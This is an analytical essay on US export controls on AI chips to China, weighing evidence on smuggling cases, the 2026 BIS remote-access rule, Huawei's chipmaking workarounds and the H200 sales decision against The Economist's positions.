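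The paper's pessimism looks better founded when the aim is to keep chips from the Chinese army. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Fifty-six chips would not help an AI lab much, but they could be plenty for a weapons-research group, and no realistic amount of enforcement would catch every purchase of that size.

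### What better enforcement could do

The leader treated BIS's weakness as a reason for simpler rules. It could equally be a reason to strengthen BIS, since a few dozen more inspectors would cost very little compared with the billions of dollars of chips at stake. How much they would catch depends on whether thousands of people each smuggle a few chips or most smuggled chips come from a few large orders.

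Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions suggests that most diverted chips leak through large orders, since two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the computing power on it. The true pattern is probably less lopsided, because large cases are more likely to come to light. C4ADS traced 50 smaller shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. They were worth $13.4m in total, just over 0.5% of the sum in the Supermicro case, though C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the traffic.

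In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server-maker Supermicro, and two other men with conspiring to smuggle servers containing banned Nvidia chips to China. According to the allegations described in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026), the servers went through an unnamed company in South-East Asia, which became one of Supermicro's biggest customers, and sales reached $2.5bn. The accused allegedly showed dummy servers to auditors and later to an inspector from BIS. Mr Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026), and prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself.

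If the allegations are true, they support what one server executive had told The Economist, that properly verifying every end user was "practically impossible". But the buyer was conspicuous. Mr Grunewald, the source of the paper's 2025 estimate, says that in most of the known cases a little-known company orders far more chips than it has any obvious use for, and gets them. In *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), he notes that the servers a Bangkok firm reportedly received in the Supermicro affair would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. All of Thailand has only a few hundred, so an official in Washington could have spotted the problem without travelling there.

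Prosecutors also say that in early 2025 Mr Liaw urged his contact to hurry: "We need to speed these up before May 13!" The date fits the diffusion rule, which would have brought South-East Asia under licensing. The Economist had welcomed the end of that rule. The rule might not have stopped the trade, but Mr Liaw seems to have expected it to make business harder.

The Carnegie Endowment made the wider case for such a rule days before its repeal. In 2023 America had restricted chip exports to the Middle East and Central Asia, partly for fear that the chips would go on to China, and smuggling had then appeared in South-East Asia. Carnegie argued that controls there would only move the smuggling again, perhaps to India or Latin America, and that a system covering most of the world would prevent this. It agreed with the paper that the Biden version had serious flaws, and proposed to fix them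 by letting in more allies, giving India more chips and dropping some limits on trusted cloud companies. It also proposed cutting the licence-free allowance from about 1,700 chips to 300, because a buyer with several shell companies could collect a great many chips under the higher limit.

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, draws the opposite conclusion to Carnegie's. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* he argues that controls on compute cannot work without "dragging ever-expanding parts of the digital economy" into them. He and Carnegie agree that country-by-country controls will keep spreading, but they disagree about whether the lead over China is worth the trouble, which no evidence about smuggling can settle.

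### The rule on remote access

Better customs checks would not have stopped Chinese companies from renting banned chips abroad. A Chinese company could generally use such chips legally in Malaysia, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Mr Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of the AI compute available to Chinese companies.

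Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6bn of Nvidia servers and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. American officials suspect that it also smuggled some into China, which Megaspeed denies. When Nvidia audited the company in 2025, it could not find about 50,000 chips, but it later said it had located substantially all of them. Nvidia's boss, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job after he admitted to an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom the American government suspects of spying for China. Nvidia began investigating him on November 8th 2026, after the admission.

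A week later BIS released a rule on remote access. BIS (2026) stated, very unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Stuttaford (2026) writes in *Nvidia*, a National Review post, that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, had reportedly favoured a more lenient approach.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which took effect on November 19th and controls the chips that go into a data centre, not the rental contract. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on that scale have 90 days to get a licence. The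 rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and formally repeals most of the diffusion rule. Brazil's inclusion bears out Carnegie's guess about Latin America.

Renting should be easier to police than smuggling. A data centre can't easily be moved, uses a lot of electricity and has to serve its customer month after month, so it is more like an EUV machine than a smuggled chip. The rule also applies based on a customer's ultimate parent company, which addresses the use of local subsidiaries that a lawyer described to The Economist in 2025. It is less effective against nominally independent companies, and it still relies on sellers to know, and admit, who they are supplying.

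Several bills in Congress would go further. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reported that a House committee had advanced a batch of them in April. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) explains that the Remote Access Security Act would add control over cloud services to export law. The Chip Security Act would make companies check where their chips are, which bears directly on the paper's claim that AI chips cannot be tracked. Nvidia had suggested in 2025 that software could report a chip's location, though it said that remote off-switches would create dangerous vulnerabilities. If location checks proved hard to fool, much of the contrast between AI chips and EUV machines would disappear.

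In a leader on November 18th 2026, headlined *America must get serious about Chinese chip spying* (2026), the paper called for more vigilance. That is compatible with the old objection to licensing half the world. The clearest statement on the controls themselves comes from the business pages, which do not speak for the paper. In May 2025 its reporters predicted that new limits on cloud providers would "probably fail". The headline on December 1st 2026 was *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* (2026), with the line "But their effect will be temporary" beneath it.

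## Whether controls speed up China's own chip industry

The prediction that America's latest controls will have only a temporary effect rests on an argument The Economist has made for years. Chinese companies that cannot count on American chips have a reason to use Chinese ones. Their orders give Chinese chipmakers the money to improve their chips, and as the chips improve, the controls matter less. The May 2025 leader called this decline the control's half-life.

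The claim that controls have a half-life, taken literally, is a modest objection to them. If the effect of a control halves every five years, its total effect equals that of a control that works at full strength for about seven years and then stops (5 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 7.2), which America might welcome. The Economist has sometimes gone further and argued that controls backfire, leaving Chinese firms stronger than if America had kept selling to them. Improvements in Chinese chips are enough to support the claim that controls weaken over time, but showing that they backfire requires a comparison with a world without controls, in which Chinese firms would also have improved.

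### Huawei's recovery

The Economist made the bolder claim in June 2024 that America's attacks on Huawei had "only made it stronger". The article was headlined "America's assassination attempt on Huawei is backfiring", and Econlib (2024), an economics blog, quoted its central passage. Huawei's net profit in the first quarter had risen by 564% on the year before, to 19.7bn yuan ($2.7bn). The company was selling phones again, its sales of telecoms equipment were growing, and it had replaced many foreign parts and programs with Chinese ones.

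A rise of 564% means that profit a year earlier was only about 3bn yuan, so the figure reflects how far Huawei had fallen as well as how well it had recovered. ITIF's *Backfire*, a report by a Washington think-tank that agrees with The Economist, shows that Huawei had 20% of the world's smartphone market in 2019, almost none after the controls, and 4% by the end of 2024. Its chip-design arm's share of phone processors fell from 16% in 2020 to zero in 2022, then recovered to 4% in early 2025. Huawei kept its share of the telecoms-equipment market, which was 29% in early 2018 and 31% in 2024. The company survived and came to depend more on customers at home, but these figures don't show that it is stronger than it would have been without the controls.

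There is better evidence that Huawei has become less vulnerable. Huawei says that by 2023 it had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards. Its operating system, HarmonyOS, runs on more than a billion devices. ITIF estimates that American suppliers missed out on over $33bn of sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024, and much of that business will not come back even if America lifts the controls. But advanced AI chips are harder to replace than software, because making them requires machines that China cannot buy.

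China's state broadcaster took up the article later that month. CGTN's *The Economist* (2024) quoted the article's "bigger lesson", that cutting Huawei off had "increased its incentives to innovate", and said China had been warning of exactly this. It also included the article's concession that sanctions had held the company back at first. Beijing benefits from citing a Western newspaper that says sanctions fail, but the newspaper could still be right. However, if the controls were making Huawei stronger, it would be a little odd for the Chinese government to complain about them so persistently.

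### Working around the limits

In October 2025 The Economist looked at how Chinese chipmakers work around their limits, the worst of which is the lack of EUV machines. SMIC has to print with older deep-ultraviolet machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. That is too coarse to print the finest lines in one pass, so chipmakers build up the pattern in several, a method called multipatterning. Fortune (2026) reports that Huawei's patents show it trying a version called self-aligned quadruple patterning. The machine first prints widely spaced lines. Engineers then coat the sides of each line with a thin film and remove the line, which leaves two lines where there was one. Repeating the process leaves four.

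Every extra step takes time and adds chances for error. SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's best process and compared it with a chip made with N6, an older TSMC process. SMIC packed in transistors about as densely, but it needed far more multipatterning and could not match N6 on cost or maturity. Huawei's chip performed much like those in the best Android phones of three years earlier. The comparison is a fairly good measure of how the controls affect manufacturing, since TSMC could buy any tools it wanted, though TSMC also has more experience.

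Manufacturing defects are a bigger problem for AI chips because the chips are large. In the simplest model, the share of dies (single pieces of silicon) that work is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. Epoch AI notes that Huawei shrank its processor dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, to about 400 in its successor, the 950, probably so that more of them would work. With 0.3 defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen for illustration, about 14% of the larger dies would work and 30% of the smaller ones. The smaller dies have less room for circuits, however.

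Another workaround is to connect more chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and Huawei plans a system of 8,192. In a system that big, distant chips share connections that can become congested, so programmers have to keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Large systems also use more power and break down more often. Even so, Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia in linking chips together.

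Software can help too. Jiang reported in *DeepSeek's 'UE8M0 FP8' innovation seen as boost for China's AI self-sufficiency* that in August 2025 DeepSeek said it had trained a model using UE8M0 FP8, a number format suited to "home-grown chips soon to be released". FP8 stores each number in eight bits instead of 16 or 32. The technology blog Interconnected explains that this gives up precision for efficiency, since shorter numbers need less memory and computation. UE8M0 is a format for the scaling factors that keep blocks of such numbers in a usable range. It can represent only powers of two, which makes the scaling easy to build into a chip.

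These methods let China do more computing but don't necessarily narrow the gap, because American companies can use most of them too, with better chips. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Mr Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek's roughly 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent B-series chips.

### Selling the H200

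If controls help Huawei, selling Nvidia's chips to China might hold Huawei back. America tried this idea inconsistently in 2025. The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 in April and let them resume in July. On December 8th Mr Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the much better H200, with the American government taking a 25% cut.

In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach summarise the case made by Mr Huang of Nvidia and David Sacks, then Mr Trump's AI adviser, for selling China chips two generations old. They argued that the sales would earn money while America kept the best chips, and would keep Chinese programmers using CUDA, Nvidia's software, which is expensive to leave because companies have to rewrite their programs. Critics replied that compute was America's main advantage and that Mr Trump was selling it. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think-tank,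 said that the H200 would outperform anything China could make until 2028.

The Economist reported both sides that month and called the plan flawed. It said the H200 was over six times as powerful as the H20, and that Huawei would have nothing to match it before late 2027. It also put local suppliers' share of China's $26bn spending on AI chips at 60%. On these figures, China would get computing power it could not make, while America would be trying to create dependence among customers who already did most of their spending with local suppliers. Mr Sacks himself had doubts within the week. Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reported him as saying that the Chinese were "rejecting our chips".

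Shashank Joshi, the paper's defence editor, was harsher in a post on X, calling the decision an "extraordinary abdication of tech competition" (quoted in Carroll (2025), *Trump's Nvidia move could help China win the AI war, analysts say*). The post is not a statement of the paper's position. It is hard to reconcile with the May 2025 leader, but it is consistent with the July 2025 leader, which argued against easing the controls.

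### Market share and computing power

The 60% figure is a share of what Chinese buyers spent, in a market where they could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power in 2025 as Nvidia would worldwide. Both can be true, because Huawei can do well in a small market that its strongest competitor cannot fully enter.

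Chinese chips also provide less computing per dollar. Epoch AI calculates that, on paper, Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much computing per dollar as Huawei's 950DT. If that ratio held for the whole Chinese market, the 60% of spending that goes to Chinese chips would buy only about 30% of the compute. The real share is probably higher, because the Nvidia chips that China could buy legally were much worse than the B300.

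The Council's 5% was deliberately generous. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate. On more ordinary assumptions, the figure was under 3%. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei did make 800,000, and expected 1.5m in 2026. Huawei therefore made far more chips than most people had forecast, but this made little difference to the gap with Nvidia because its chips are so much weaker. Epoch AI puts them at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23m for Nvidia, or less than 4%.

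The chips also relied on foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. This type of memory consists of stacked dies placed next to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Chinese firms had bought more than 10m stacks before America restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips that year will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, while another 750,000 will use a slower type. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

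If these estimates are right, the controls on memory and chipmaking tools will keep constraining China for years. Epoch AI estimates that even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei's output in 2030 will be no more than 18% of Nvidia's in 2028. Forecasts so far ahead can be wrong, and Huawei plans to get round its density problem by stacking layers of circuits, though not in its AI chips until 2030.

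### How much the controls caused

China wanted its own chip industry before America tried to hold it back. CSIS, another Washington think-tank, dates the policy to the state chip fund of 2014 and the Made in China 2025 plan of the following year. Huawei foresaw American restrictions even earlier, in 2012, and spent heavily to prepare for them, according to ITIF. The controls therefore do not account for everything Chinese chipmakers have achieved since 2019.

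The controls changed China's priorities. After 2018, CSIS says, self-sufficiency in chips became a top national-security priority as well as an industrial one, and it has received more than $100bn of government support and Xi Jinping's personal attention. It also became risky for Chinese companies to buy the best chip available, which was often American.

Controls on chips and controls on tools have opposite effects, though. A ban on selling AI chips to China works rather like a Chinese tariff, because it gives Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia. Those customers also find faults in Huawei's software, which helps Huawei improve it, and Huawei needs the help. Epoch AI recounts that when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent its own engineers and still could not complete a run, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. A ban on selling tools and memory limits how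 many chips Huawei can make, however many customers it has. The Council on Foreign Relations says Huawei already cannot meet Chinese demand for its 910C chip. More demand might therefore raise Huawei's profits and pay for research, but Huawei can't make many more chips soon.

The incentive to replace American suppliers is also hard to remove. Wang and Delach describe the lesson Chinese commentators drew from the sudden halt to H20 sales in April 2025. The state newspaper Economic Daily argued that temporarily loosening controls could not repair the loss of trust. So America would gain little by lifting controls in the hope that China would give up on self-reliance, and tightening them would add little to an already strong incentive. But either decision would change China's supply of chips within months. The self-reliance argument was a better reason not to start controls in 2018, when The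 Economist warned that China would be hard to stop, than it is to end them now.

Whether the controls benefit America also depends on when the most important advances in AI come. Suppose that controls hold China back until 2032 but leave it with a better chip industry after that. America benefits if the advances come before 2032, but if they come later, it has helped to build a stronger competitor. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) makes a version of this argument, defining superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses people at all intellectual work. It favours selling the H200 because AI progress seemed to have stalled. Progress has since sped up, which removes that reason for selling but does not show that superintelligence will arrive before the controls stop holding China back.

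A self-reliant China could also be more dangerous. Econlib quotes an article in Foreign Affairs arguing that a China cut off from Western markets would have less to lose in a confrontation. That applies to Taiwan, because stopping TSMC's factories would hurt China less if it no longer needed their chips.

### The chips in Hong Kong

The H200 decision tested how China would respond when America offered to sell it chips. In December 2025 Trivium China (2025), a research firm, predicted that Beijing would not let in many H200s, because they would slow the adoption of Chinese chips. Beijing approved 400,000 for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent early in 2026, but American security reviews held up the licences, and the first deliveries came only in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that ByteDance and Tencent were each allowed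 perhaps 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia had sold $2.4bn of H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25th. On November 17th Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim boss, said the company was no longer shipping them but did not explain why.

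An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong represented roughly two-thirds of all the computing power Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce in 2026. That is a lot of computing power to give up to help Chinese chipmakers. The Council on Foreign Relations had said China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Beijing has now held back the much better H200 too, so unless it is waiting for an even better chip, it is probably serious about self-reliance.

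This partly supports The Economist's claim that American controls help Chinese chipmakers, since Beijing behaves as if keeping Nvidia out helps them. But it also shows that China will protect its chipmakers even without American controls, and that its AI companies would still buy from Nvidia if their government let them.

Semafor reported in July that Chinese chipmakers' first-half profits had risen by 2,850%, and took this as a sign that China could overcome its shortage of compute. But profits are a poor measure of that, because scarcity lets a company charge more for what it makes.

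Chinese AI labs have been less confident. A week after the remote-access rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cited unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot, one of China's leading labs, expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing power entirely. Moonshot would have no reason to expect such a delay if Chinese chips could easily replace the ones it rents abroad. This is a forecast, and a slow 2027 would still be compatible with The Economist's view that the effect will be temporary.

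Another Chinese lab, Z.AI, built its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips, and Brookings had cited the model as a reason to doubt that controls work. The Business Times reported that Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was already late, partly because American labs had got better at preventing distillation, and that the new rule could delay it until 2027. In the meantime Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750bn parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models three or four times its size.
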